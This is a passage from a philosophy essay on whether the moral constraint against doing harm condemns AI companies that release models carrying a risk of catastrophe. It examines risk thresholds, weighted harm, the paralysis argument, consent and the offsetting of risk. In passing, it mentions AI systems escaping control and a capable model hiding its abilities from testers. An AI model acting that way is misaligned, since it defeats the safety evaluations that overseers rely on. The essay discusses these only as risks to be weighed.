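A's own policy can also affect *q*. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Under the revised policy, it would stop delaying if it no longer believed that it had "a significant lead". Suppose A and B both have this policy and neither is ahead. Neither will delay, and each can truthfully say that the other would build anyway, although both might have waited if they could have trusted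 each other. To justify building by pointing to B, A needs to know what B would do if A stopped and B could verify that A had stopped.

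## Whether the rule against harming covers a risk of harm

A company that builds a dangerous AI system doesn't know that the system will kill anyone. In Case 3, company A's own system carries a 5% risk, so there is a 95% chance that A never does the harm the constraint forbids. Philosophers mostly worked out the constraint with examples in which the outcome is certain: the boulder will hit Victor, and the jeep will crush the man on the road. Anyone who applies it to AI developers has to explain what it implies for people who only might do harm.

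We can't judge A's conduct only by whether the system ends up killing people. An example of Frank Jackson's, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, shows why. Jill is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. One drug will probably relieve it without curing it. Of two other drugs, one will cure him completely and one will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. Jill ought to prescribe the first drug, although she knows that one of the others would be better. If his death counts as −100, a cure as +100 and relief as +90, each of the other drugs has an expected value of 0, against 90 for the first. If she gambled on one of them and happened to cure him, people would still blame her.

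So a company that takes a 5% risk of killing everyone may have acted wrongly even if no one dies. But the constraint against harming may not explain why, since a consequentialist can condemn Jill's gamble too.

### Three ways to extend the rule

The simplest extension of the rule, which forbids any act that might do harm, is unworkable because ordinary acts carry some risk. Unruh (2020) notes in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* that driving risks accidents, using a gas oven risks an explosion, and cooking for friends risks poisoning them. Häggström thinks that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, which he puts above 10⁻³⁰, because wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. A rule against any risk would therefore condemn everybody, including AI developers. A rule that applied only to harm that was certain would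 be too weak, because it would permit reckless driving.

A second rule is that the constraint forbids acts whose chance of doing harm is above a limit, say 5%, and doesn't apply to acts with a lower chance.

The third rule weighs risks instead of sorting them. In Unruh's version, the reason against an act that might do harm is stronger than the reason against one that is equally likely to merely allow it. She leaves open how much stronger, and how the reason grows with the probability. One simple way to fill this in is to multiply the expected harm that someone does by a fixed weight, *w*, and add the expected harm that they allow:

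weighted harm = (*w* × expected harm done) + expected harm allowed.

The best option is then the one with the lowest total. A consequentialist sets *w* at 1. Anyone who agrees with Foot that the rescuers may not run over one man to save five must set it above 5. Unruh notes that many deontologists would accept killing one person to save a million, so for them *w* is below a million. The table applies the formula to company A, in percentage points of risk.

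| Weight on harm done | A stays out | A builds, Case 1 | A builds, Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 1.33 | 20 | 26.7 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 75 |

In Case 2, any weight above 1.33 makes building the worse option. If A's victims have the same claim against it as the man on the road has against the rescuers, the five points of risk that A removes are far too few to justify what it does. The developers' best hope is to show that the weight should be much lower when someone else would have endangered the same people.

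The probability of death may also affect how bad a killing is. Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that riskier killings of innocent people are worse than less risky ones, because the killer shows the victim more disrespect and does more to undermine his security. If that is right, a company whose system wipes out a town has done something worse if it thought the chance of this was 15% than if it thought the chance was 1%, even though the death toll is the same.

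### Two releases at 3% each

Limits on probability appeal to people who think that a constraint can never give way, because they permit everyday acts, such as driving, that carry a small risk of killing someone. Jackson and Smith (2006) raised a problem for this approach in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Shooting him kills an innocent person if he has no idea what he is about to do, but not if he means to kill the ten. Nobody can be sure which is true, so a limit permits the shot only if the chance that he is innocent is low enough.

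Now imagine two skiers on two slopes, each with a 3% chance of being innocent, and a limit of 5%. It is permissible to shoot the first and permissible to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (0.97 × 0.97) = 5.9%,

so a plan to shoot both exceeds the limit. The rule allows each act and forbids the pair. A company with two models, each 3% likely to cause a catastrophe, would get the same contradictory advice.

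In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that the puzzle disappears if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. The first skier can object to the 3% chance that he is innocent and gets shot anyway, but shooting the second skier doesn't raise that chance. No individual faces the combined risk of 5.9%, so nobody is entitled to object to it.

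This seems right about the skiers, but it doesn't help an AI company, because its two releases endanger the same people. Each person faces a 5.9% chance of death and can object to the whole risk. So on the individual-based view, a limit has to cover everything a company does to a given person. With a limit of 5%, the company could release one model at 3%, or five models at 1% each (4.9% in total), and would then have to stop for good.

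A 5% limit on risk is harder to apply when several companies are involved. If ten companies each release one model with a 3% risk, everyone faces a 26% chance of catastrophe, although no company has exceeded the limit. Each person has a complaint about the 26% risk, but can hold only 3% against any one company. Parfit's idea that people can act wrongly as members of a group that together does harm would account for the full 26%, but then no company could work out what it may do without knowing what the other nine are doing.

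Unruh raises a different objection, about risks that are already above the limit. If a slippery road has already put a pedestrian in that much danger, a driver who speeds up as he approaches her plainly does something wrong, but the limit cannot explain what. Unruh also mentions the common complaint that any particular limit is arbitrary. Later defenders have tried to justify a limit by appealing to how much a person must know before acting, or to stochastic dominance, the principle of preferring one option to another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some.

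Shelly Kagan suggests a sliding limit, under which an act that is less likely to do harm needs to achieve less good to be permissible. Douglas Portmore objects that this makes the number of people at risk irrelevant. If a 1% risk to one person is acceptable for some benefit, so is a 1% risk to each of many people for the same benefit. This is a serious fault when a technology could kill everybody. The weighing rule avoids it because expected harm rises with the number of people at risk. Unruh thinks that anyone who accepts that constraints can sometimes be overridden doesn't need a limit, because a tiny chance of doing harm is a weak reason against an act and ordinary benefits can outweigh it.

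### Where people have put the limit

People outside philosophy still find limits on risk natural. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that someone would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and he puts his own at 2%. With 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 160 million expected deaths. According to Häggström, Aaronson defends the number by arguing that plenty of other things threaten to destroy humanity and that AI might save us from some of them. So he has already weighed one danger against others to reach 2%. Someone who thought the other dangers were small, or doubted that AI would help with them, should choose a lower figure.

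Häggström doesn't give an exact Faust parameter, but he places his own far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. Including future generations would raise his figure of 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk to 10 billion, using Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Häggström has come to think that bringing in future generations is an impractical detour, since the prospect of AI killing everyone now alive is reason enough to act.

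Aaronson's 2% applies to the development of AI as a whole. If companies applied it to each model instead, the releases of all of them would count towards the 35 after which, by Häggström's calculation, extinction is more likely than survival. Four companies that each released three such models a year would reach that total within three years. To keep the combined risk of 35 releases down to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

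### Asking the people at risk

Aaronson treats the acceptable level of risk as a matter of individual judgment. That works for someone deciding whether to climb a mountain, but an AI company that acts on its own judgment takes the risk on behalf of everyone else. Häggström compares such a company to a taxi driver who could save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, although the driver, unlike the company, asks his passengers first.

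Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. Extending this requirement to AI raises a problem that Sven Ove Hansson has described in large engineering projects. If everyone affected has a veto, one person could stop any dam, railway or vaccine factory. If nobody has one, some people bear a risk they haven't agreed to, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent. Häggström agrees and concludes that the medical requirement doesn't apply to AI. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and finds that this hasn't happened.

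A vote would be much better than no vote, but it couldn't do everything that consent does for a patient. A majority can outvote people who never agreed, and voters in the United States cannot consent for people in Kenya.

According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject, whether or not anyone has been asked to accept them. Endörfer (2025) applies this theory to air travel in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. In the paper's example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when debris from an aeroplane hits him. Ten million people live under flight paths as he does, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury.

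Contractualists disagree about when to judge Jeb's complaint. On the *ex ante* view, it is judged before the accident, when he could object only to a tiny risk. That is a smaller burden than a ban on flying would be for travellers, so flying is permissible. On the *ex post* view, it is judged after the accident, when he has lost an arm, and it was foreseeable that somebody would. His complaint then looks stronger than any traveller's, so flying seems wrong. Endörfer thinks that people who take the *ex post* view can avoid banning air travel by requiring full compensation for victims.

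The risk of extinction from AI fits neither side of this debate very well. The danger to each person isn't tiny. A 5% risk is 50,000 times Jeb's, and it is a risk of death. But it isn't foreseeable that somebody will die either, since there is a 95% chance that nobody will and a 5% chance that everybody will. Compensation, which makes it easier to accept the risk from aeroplanes overhead, would be impossible because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. It would be possible after smaller AI disasters, if the company could afford it.

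A's position is better than an airline's in one respect. Jeb gets nothing from flying, whereas the people whom A endangers in Case 2 are also the people it makes safer. If they were sure that these were the only options, they would have good reason to prefer that A build. But a surgeon is supposed to ask a patient's permission even when the operation would improve the patient's chances. MacAskill's argument that the victims of climate change would want the engineer to take the job has the same weakness. It concerns what people would have reason to agree to, and not their authority to decide, which Quinn and Woollard thought the constraint was there to protect. Since A can't ask everybody, the lack of consent may not settle whether it may build, but A can't honestly claim that the people it endangers have agreed.

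### The paralysis argument

The weighing rule needs no limit, but it may forbid almost everything. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) gives the example of driving to the supermarket to buy milk. The car slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. Someone is then born who would not otherwise have existed, and whatever that person does is partly a result of the drive. That person and their descendants will drive too. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. Over the centuries, the trip can be expected to cause a great many early deaths, and to prevent about as many because other people who would have caused fatal accidents are never born.

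A consequentialist can let the chances of saving and killing people cancel out, though no one can work out which is larger. Defenders of a constraint against harm can't do this so easily. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine being offered a dollar to roll a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll low, you save a stranger's life, and if you roll average or high, you kill one. Most people who believe in constraints will say that you shouldn't roll, because a chance of saving someone doesn't make up for a chance of killing someone else. But every trip to the shops also carries some chance of saving a stranger and some chance of killing one.

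If you sit motionless at home, people will also die who would have lived if you had gone out, but you will only have allowed those deaths. So if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and harder to justify by pointing to equal benefits, you should sit still for as much of your life as you can. MacAskill and Mogensen offer this as an absurd result that defenders of constraints have to avoid, and suggest that the most promising way to do so is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future.

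A rule against harming that forbids driving to buy milk, because the drive might kill someone, is no use for criticising AI companies. Defenders of the rule therefore need a version that permits the drive but still applies to releasing a system that might kill everyone.

Unruh considers two natural replies and finds both inadequate. The first is that the deaths are unforeseeable, but a driver who has read the argument can foresee that there will be deaths, just not whose. If you knew that a chemical would eventually poison a well, you would have a reason not to pour it in, even if you didn't know when it would turn poisonous or who would be drinking. The second reply is that people must be free to take ordinary risks, because a ban on cars and ovens would leave them with very little say over their own bodies and belongings. That justifies small risks, but here causing a death is almost certain.

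Unruh's own answer depends on how much risk each person faced before the act. If Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, from which it will probably fall, she endangers drivers who were safe until then. Now suppose a rock is already on the rail, and Ann swaps it for another that is equally likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock hits someone, Ann has done harm, but she has not raised any given driver's risk of being hit. Unruh thinks the trip to the supermarket resembles the swap, because for any person who will live 200 years from now, the trip is as likely to prevent their early death as to cause it.

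In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), her later paper on the problem, the claim is that when an act raises nobody's prior risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has this backwards. Its summary of Unruh makes doing harm harder to justify *only* when nobody's risk goes up.)

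Someone might object that the driver still knows she will have killed somebody. Unruh responds by imagining a demon who forces you either to drive to the supermarket or to fire a gun at a sleeping stranger's hand. The gun has a huge number of chambers, and only one is loaded. Nobody believes you should shoot at the stranger, yet that would be the right choice if knowing that you will have caused a death were what mattered, because the gun will almost certainly not go off and the drive will almost certainly kill someone in the end.

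In a harder case from Kamm, a town considers buying an ambulance whose onboard AI will make it run over anyone in its way when that would save more people inside. The purchase lowers every resident's risk of dying, but it still looks wrong. Unruh replies that the rule against harming applies to each kind of harm separately, so a lower risk of dying untreated doesn't cancel a higher risk of being run over. A more recent example from Kowalczyk, described in the blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, raises the same problem. Three people are hidden in suitcases, one above a track and two on it, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the top suitcase off would save the two people below, cutting each person's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third. Deontologists disagree about whether to push. Unruh can say that pushing creates a new risk, the risk of being pushed,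 but her answer then depends heavily on how finely we sort harms into kinds.

### Why a foreseen danger is different

A shopper has no more reason to expect that her trip will kill any particular person than that it will save them. An AI developer's evidence is not balanced in this way, because its staff have specific reasons to think that the system could kill people, most of whom are alive now, and can say roughly how. If nobody else were building such a system, A's would raise everyone's risk from nothing to 15% or 20%. On Unruh's view, the constraint would then apply at full strength, and A could not use the paralysis argument to escape it.

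But in Cases 1 and 2, B is ready to build, and A looks much like Ann swapping the rocks. Everyone faces a 20% risk if A stays out and at most 20% if A builds. If we take Unruh's claim at face value, the weight on A's harm falls to 1, the top row of the table. Building is then no worse than staying out in Case 1, and better in Case 2. Unruh introduced the principle to keep the constraint from having absurd implications, but it is also one of the best philosophical defences available to a careful AI company.

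I doubt it is as good as it looks. The torturer Franz doesn't raise his prisoner's risk either, because Hans would have done the same. If the principle were true without exception, torturing the prisoner would be no harder to justify than letting Hans do it. Unruh can add that Franz intends to cause pain, since her account allows intentions to matter. But her argument also uses a weaker claim of Woollard's, that harming someone is "significantly easier to justify" if it doesn't leave them worse off. The weaker claim explains the supermarket trip nearly as well, because even a slight benefit can outweigh a weak reason against going. We needn't say that the reason has disappeared. In Case 2, a little of the extra weight on doing harm is enough to make building worse than staying out. If B's readiness to build reduced the weight from 5 to 1.5, A's building would still score 22.5, against 20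 for staying out.

The comparison with Ann also assumes that the first rock is already on the rail. B's system doesn't exist yet, and in Case 1 any doubt about whether B would build it means that A adds to everyone's risk. To that extent, A is placing a rock rather than replacing one. Unruh also stipulates that Ann cannot remove the old rock. She suspects that people who see no moral difference between placing a rock and replacing one are really thinking that Ann ought to remove the rock. A company that could help stop B's project is like someone who could remove it.

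Whether A increases a risk also depends on how harms are sorted into kinds. If death by AI is a single kind, A doesn't increase the risk of it. But suppose B's system would most likely kill people by helping terrorists make a virus, and A's by escaping control. If these are different kinds of harm, A lowers one risk and creates another, like the town with its ambulance. Unruh doesn't settle which description is right.

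### Whose probability counts

All these calculations use a probability, and people disagree widely about what it is for AI. Someone at A may think the risk is 1% while a critic thinks it is 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on uncertainty distinguishes three senses in which a person ought to do something. Relative to the facts, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug will cure her patient. Relative to her beliefs, what she ought to do depends on how likely she thinks each outcome is. Relative to her evidence, it depends on how likely the evidence makes each outcome. What she ought to do in the last two senses can differ if she believes something the evidence doesn't support.

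The forum post *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* argues for the second sense, in reply to Scott Alexander's essay on the rules that might forbid helping AI companies. It says nobody would think a moral rule forbids working for a company that uses AI to help puppies. The supposed rule applies only because the company might cause extinction, so someone who breaks it must believe the company might do so. A critic who accuses a researcher of breaking the rule, based on the critic's own forecast, is really complaining that the researcher has the facts wrong and should say so. The post concludes that such rules are consequentialism presented as deontology if they don't refer to the actor's beliefs.

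One commenter objected that "thou shalt not kill" is useful because it is short and clear, and that it becomes worthless for coordinating a community if everyone may judge the circumstances for themselves. The post's author answered that people already read it as a ban on murder, which involves intent, and that they drive cars and expose others to pollution without thinking they have broken it.

The advice to critics is sensible, but the argument fails to distinguish intention from belief, and the constraint against doing harm doesn't depend on intention. A rule also doesn't become consequentialist because it depends on the evidence instead of the actor's opinion. Under such a rule, a 5% chance of killing people can still be worse than a 5% chance of failing to save them. No consequentialist rule treats the difference between killing and failing to save as important in itself.

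If the rule depended only on what an AI company believed about the risk, it would perversely restrict companies more the more seriously they took the danger. It would bind someone as worried as Hubinger but not an executive who had never thought about the matter. A rule based on the evidence doesn't reward complacency in this way. It also gives safety-motivated developers no excuse, because their own risk estimates are part of the evidence. An honest mistake about the risk still reduces blame, as it does when a company wrongly thinks its system is safer than its rival's.

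The physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them judged this very unlikely, but they ended their report, in a sentence Häggström quotes, by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, so there was in fact no such danger. But given what the physicists knew at the time, they took some risk with everyone's life, and the later discovery doesn't change whether they were entitled to take it.

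Similarly, OpenAI judged in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own. It called for more research and released the model. Häggström thinks that developers must show before a release that the risk is small, and that current testing methods can't show this, partly because a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers. A company also has much control over how much evidence exists. If it skips a test for fear of the result, the lack of bad news is no evidence that the system is safe.

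## Whether a developer can offset the risk it creates

In Case 3, company A releases a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone, and also does safety work that cuts the risk posed by B's system from 20% to 12%. If the rule against doing harm covers the 5% risk, A can argue that it has removed more risk than it added. Airline passengers make a similar claim when they pay to plant trees that will absorb as much carbon as their flight released. Most philosophical writing on offsetting concerns greenhouse gases, but the arguments also apply to A.

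### Three boat trips

In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) propose a test for when a risk-reducing act can make up for a risky one. They develop the test through cases about a river, which Berkey retells in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* In these cases, boats release a toxin, and each trip causes an average of one cancer death in the town downstream.

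A man goes boating and runs a machine that extracts as much toxin as his boat releases. Barry and Cullity think this is permissible, because the townspeople face the same risk as if he had stayed at home. That comparison uses the *standard baseline*, the risk people would face if the agent did none of the acts in question.

Suppose the townspeople have hired him to extract the toxin. He takes out the agreed amount, then goes boating and puts the same amount back. The river is again no more toxic than if he had done nothing, but he was obliged to make it cleaner. Barry and Cullity therefore add a *moralized baseline*, the risk people would face if the agent did what he was already obliged to do to protect them and nothing else. Compared with that baseline, his trip causes one expected death.

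In the last case, the man's neighbour Ned is planning a boat trip. The man pays Ned to cancel it and goes boating himself. Assuming he had no duty to pay Ned to cancel, he passes the test under both baselines, since the river ends up as toxic as it would have been anyway. Barry and Cullity still think he acts wrongly. They explain this with an *attributional baseline*, which leaves out both the agent's own acts and the risky act he prevents someone else from performing. On this baseline, neither man goes out and no new toxin is added, so the man is answerable for all the toxin from his trip.

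An agent has to pass on every baseline, including a fourth that combines these three. The theory therefore treats two ways of offsetting very differently, which Barry and Cullity call sequestering and forestalling. Sequestering removes a risk, as extracting toxin does. Forestalling prevents someone else from creating a risk, as paying Ned does. In an abstract for Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022), Barry says that people can offset their emissions by removing carbon but typically can't do so by forestalling other people's emissions. One could defend this by saying that Ned has no right to poison the town, so his plan can't create an allowance of poison for somebody else to use.

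### Company A and the baselines

Barry and Cullity wrote about boats and carbon, so the table extends their theory to other cases. It compares the total risk if A builds with the risk at each baseline.

| Baseline | Case 2: 15% if A builds | Case 3: 17% if A builds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: A does nothing | 20%, so A passes | 20%, so A passes |
| Moralized: A does only what it already owes | 20%, so A passes if it owes nothing | 12%, so A fails if it owes the safety work |
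| Attributional: neither A's acts nor the risky act A prevents | 0%, so A fails | 20%, so A passes if it prevents no risky act of B's |

Case 2 has the same structure as the deal with Ned. B drops out, A releases a system in its place, and A gets no credit for the 20% risk that B would have imposed. The important difference is that A's system is less dangerous than the one it replaces. Berkey writes that Barry and Cullity suggest at one point that forestalling might be justified if it is necessary to reduce the total risk. But when they later discuss a case in which it does reduce the total, they say the reduction is not enough.

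A looks better in Case 3, because B builds whatever A does and the total risk of 17% is below 20%. The moralized baseline counts against A only if A already owed the world its safety work. A might owe it because it had promised the work to regulators, or because it knew of a fatal flaw in B's system and could report it with almost no sacrifice. A would then be like the hired boater, claiming credit for something it had to do anyway. Its building would add five percentage points to the 12% risk that would remain if it did only the safety work.

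The attributional baseline is less favourable to A than it first appears. One of Barry and Cullity's examples of forestalling is a traveller who pays to give people cleaner cooking stoves. The people still cook, just as B still builds, but they pollute less. A's safety methods are more like the stoves than the toxin extractor, because they change what B builds instead of removing a danger that already exists. If the methods count as forestalling, the baseline must leave out the eight points of risk that A prevents B from imposing. The baseline then falls to 12%, and A fails by five points. Safety work that repaired a system B had already released would be more like the extractor, but Amodei's argument depends on rivals adopting better practices, which is closer to the stove example.

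### Taking advantage of a rival's plans

Berkey accepts the standard and moralized baselines but thinks the attributional one forbids too much. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, each boat trip adds 100, and a boater has $100 to spend on offsetting. He can spend it all on extracting 100 units while Ned takes his own trip, which leaves 1,100 units in the river. Or he can pay Ned $50 to stay at home and use the other $50 to extract 50 units, which leaves 1,050. The townspeople would prefer the second plan. Yet Barry and Cullity's theory allows the first and forbids the second, because the river would have held only 1,000 units if neither man had gone out.

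In Berkey's view, the original deal with Ned is wrong because the man takes advantage of someone else's wrongful plan. If extractors didn't exist, nobody would be entitled to go boating for pleasure, and the man would be using Ned's willingness to go anyway as his excuse. Someone who injures an attacker to protect a victim also acts because of another person's wrongful plan, but the victim's interests justify the injury, not the defender's. Berkey concludes that one person's wrongful intentions should not make it easier or cheaper for others to impose risks permissibly. Anyone who imposes a risk must spend at least the cost of removing it completely, in whatever way lowers the total risk most.

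This is a better test for AI than the attributional baseline, because it doesn't deny A credit for making people safer just because the method involves B. But A would find it hard to pass. If A had no rivals, it could not justify selling a system with a 15% chance of killing everyone, and would have to make the system far safer or abandon it. A can go ahead only because B is reckless, and Berkey objects to this kind of discount. There is also no extractor that can remove the danger from a system that has escaped control, and Berkey thinks that buying off Ned cannot justify the boat trip at all when nobody can remove the risk.

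A's best answer is that it builds AI to protect people from B, like the person who injures an attacker, whereas Ned's neighbour protected nobody. That is true in Case 2, where the risk does fall. The answer would be more convincing if A spent whatever it saved through B's recklessness on reducing the danger further.

In *Offsetting Harm*, Deigan (2021) condemns replacement for a different reason. Deigan proposes that the rule against doing harm should instead be a rule against making a net contribution to a particular harm. Suppose a villain's machine is about to give someone a painful shock, and the pain increases with the weight on a scale. A passer-by puts a red one-pound weight on the scale and takes a blue one off. This seems permissible, although the red weight makes the shock worse than it would be without it. But someone who stops the villain's shock and then gives the victim an identical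 one acts wrongly. The passer-by's net contribution to the villain's shock is zero, whereas the person who gives the new shock contributes all of it.

Under this rule, A acts wrongly in Case 2 even though it leaves people better off, because it contributes all of the danger from its own system. A probably acts wrongly in Case 3 too. A's system and B's are more like separate dangers than parts of a single danger, so nothing A does about B's system reduces A's contribution to a catastrophe caused by A's system.

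Deigan's kind of offsetting would suit a danger that many companies contribute to at once. If company A's early release makes all its rivals hurry, and A then persuades them to accept a common delay, A may have restored as much time as it took away.

### A gun that dissolves bullets

Even the man who boats and extracts may be judged too leniently. In *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, a draft on PhilArchive, Hill imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves bullets other people have fired. You shoot recklessly into a crowd because you want to see how the gun works, and you leave the switch on long enough to save one person for each person you kill. The expected number of deaths is the same as if you had done nothing. You also haven't forestalled anyone, since the other bullets were already in the air. You therefore pass by both the standard and attributional baselines, as the boater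 does, though the shooting is plainly wrong.

The moralized baseline might condemn the shooter. If anyone who can save lives by flipping a switch is obliged to flip it, the shooter cannot count those lives as an offset. But the boater's extractor also has a switch, so the same reasoning would condemn the boater. Hill concludes that the theory must either excuse the shooter or condemn the boater, and he would condemn both.

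Referees for Hill's paper suggested a reply on Barry and Cullity's behalf. Barry and Cullity claim only that the boater's conduct isn't wrong *because of the risk it imposes*, so they could say that the shooter's fault is failing to save people he could easily have saved. Hill answers that a critic could redescribe the hired boater and the deal with Ned in the same way, and the theory would lose the cases that support it. The referees' reply is also odd because the main thing wrong with the shooter's conduct is surely that he fires into a crowd.

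Hill thinks some risks are permissible even without offsetting. He includes his own lifetime of carbon emissions, because avoiding them would mean giving up much of his life and their expected harm is about six months of one person's life. A company that stayed out of AI would also give up a lot, but a 5% risk to 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and no sacrifice a company could make is comparable.

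*The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by John, Askell and Wilkinson, presents a more general dilemma. (Amanda Askell is also the first-named author of *Claude's Constitution*.) Marvin, who enjoys arson, burns down a house with a family of six inside, then donates enough to fire safety in poor countries to prevent at least as many deaths. Intuitively, the donation doesn't make the fire permissible. But if helping strangers could make up for some smaller wrong, it would be arbitrary to deny that more help could make up for a very slightly worse one. Repeating this reasoning enough times would let a donation make up for Marvin's arson. So anyone who accepts this kind of offsetting must either allow it for murder or draw a sharp line between two wrongs that are almost equally serious.

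John and colleagues argue that there is no natural gap between killing and lesser wrongs for a defender of offsetting to rely on. A series of acts, each slightly more likely to kill than the last, connects an almost harmless act to one that is certain to kill. AI developers' actions fall somewhere in this series. Anyone who thinks a company can offset a 0.01% chance of killing everyone has to explain why it could not offset a 5% chance, or a 50% chance.

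John and colleagues think the most plausible response is that this kind of offsetting never makes a wrong act permissible. However, they doubt that someone who can do the good only by doing the harm is offsetting, and would say that such a person is choosing the lesser evil. Marvin could have made his donation without lighting the fire, but in Case 2 A cannot make B drop out without building. Their dilemma therefore applies to A only if A could have provided the benefit some other way.

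### Whether the same people benefit

Marvin's donation also fails to protect the family in the house, because it helps other people instead. Orri Stefánsson thinks carbon offsetting has a similar fault, because it doesn't reduce the risks to the people the emissions endanger. He concludes that people have stronger reasons to give the money to highly effective charities than to buy offsets, as Berkey explains in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*.

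Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply by comparing offsetting to a lottery. Someone will draw a ball from a bag to decide which of a hundred people suffers a harm, and you shake the bag just before the draw. You have very probably changed who will suffer, but everyone's chance of suffering is still one in a hundred. They argue that emitting carbon and promptly removing the same amount likewise changes whom the climate will harm, in ways nobody can predict, without making anyone more likely to be harmed.

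They contrast this with Greg, a boater who pollutes one river and cleans another. He makes one town more dangerous and another safer, and it is not clear how he could justify himself to the town he endangers. Stefánsson and Mac Willners later objected to the comparison with the lottery. In *Another Shake of the Bag*, Barry and Cullity reply that their critics misunderstood the comparison, which is meant to distinguish changing who gets harmed from worsening someone's chances.

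If extinction is the only danger, A isn't like Greg, because A's system and B's threaten the same 8 billion people. For smaller disasters, A may well be like Greg, because safety work by A that protects one hospital does nothing for the patients of another.

If an offset is delayed, some people can also bear the risk without benefiting from the offset. Barry and Cullity admit that if someone emits now and plants trees later, there is more carbon in the air in the meantime. They estimate that offsetting a lifetime of emissions with a one-year delay causes an expected harm of about four hours of lost life, which is less than the expected harm from a lifetime of driving. A delay could matter much more in AI. If A releases its system this year and B adopts A's safety methods three years later, people who die of old age in between will have borne A's risk and gained nothing. A could avoid this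 by getting B to adopt the methods before A releases its own system.

### When everyone's total risk falls

If A gets the timing right and extinction is the only danger, each person's risk of dying from AI falls from 20% to 15% in Case 2 and to 17% in Case 3. This is a careful developer's strongest defence, because A isn't sacrificing some people to save others.

Hare (2016) argues in *Should We Wish Well to All?* that we should do what is best in expectation for everybody, even where a moral theory with constraints forbids it. When we are dealing with one person, we may act in that person's expected interests, and many such dealings can add up to an interaction with a group. By this reasoning, if A may cut one person's risk from 20% to 17%, it may do the same for 8 billion people at once.

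Hare's conclusion fits one of the main explanations of why there are constraints. The philosopher Robert Nozick said that constraints reflect people's separate existences, because someone we harm for the sake of others gets no greater good in return. Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, points out that this explanation seems not to apply when an act is in everyone's interest, as far as anyone can tell beforehand. With the three people in suitcases, pushing one suitcase onto the track halves each person's risk of death. Kowalczyk calls the view that you should push in that case *ex-ante deontology*. On this view, the constraint still holds when you know who is in which suitcase.

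Kowalczyk then argues against this view with a slower version of the case. You must start pushing at noon, but everyone will peek out at one o'clock, while there is still time to stop. Pushing is in everyone's interest at noon, but by one it is clearly against the interest of whoever is on the bridge, so the constraint applies again and you stop. The trolley kills the two people on the track, as it would have if you had never started, and you have frightened the person on the bridge without helping anyone. Kowalczyk thinks that we must either keep the constraint even when breaking it would be in everyone's interest or move towards consequentialism, and he recommends consequentialism.

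This attack doesn't work when the danger is human extinction. No later discovery could show that A's system will kill Maria and spare Wilfred, because it will kill both or neither. If A found out that its system was deadlier than B's, everyone would have the same reason to want A to stop. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle of choosing what is better for everyone's prospects is not completely defined. In the suitcase case, pushing improves each person's prospects if we pick people out by name, but not if we pick out "the person on the bridge". This problem also disappears if everyone lives or dies together, because it then makes no difference how we pick people out. A is therefore more like a doctor with a single patient.

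If Carlsmith is right in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* that victims have no reason to care whether someone kills them or lets them die, it is hard to say who would have a complaint against A. Nobody would be better off facing a 20% risk from B instead of a 15% risk from A.

But people can have a complaint about how A treats them even if A makes them safer. Kieran Setiya thinks that you may push the suitcase but don't have to, because people's interest in survival is hard to weigh against the value of their autonomy. He adds that paternalism is easier to justify towards a relative or close friend. An AI company is neither to most of the people it endangers. Kowalczyk objects that the answer would be the same if the people in the suitcases were children too young to be autonomous. That may be true, but most of the people A endangers are adults, and they can object that A made the decision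 for them. This complaint has some force, but less than that of someone A had sacrificed to save others.

Byrne (2023), in *Increasing the risk that someone will die without increasing the risk that…*, defends some forms of offsetting by distinguishing the risk that someone dies from the risk that you kill them. This distinction counts against A in Case 3, because A lowers the risk that people will die from AI but raises the risk that A will kill them from zero to 5%.

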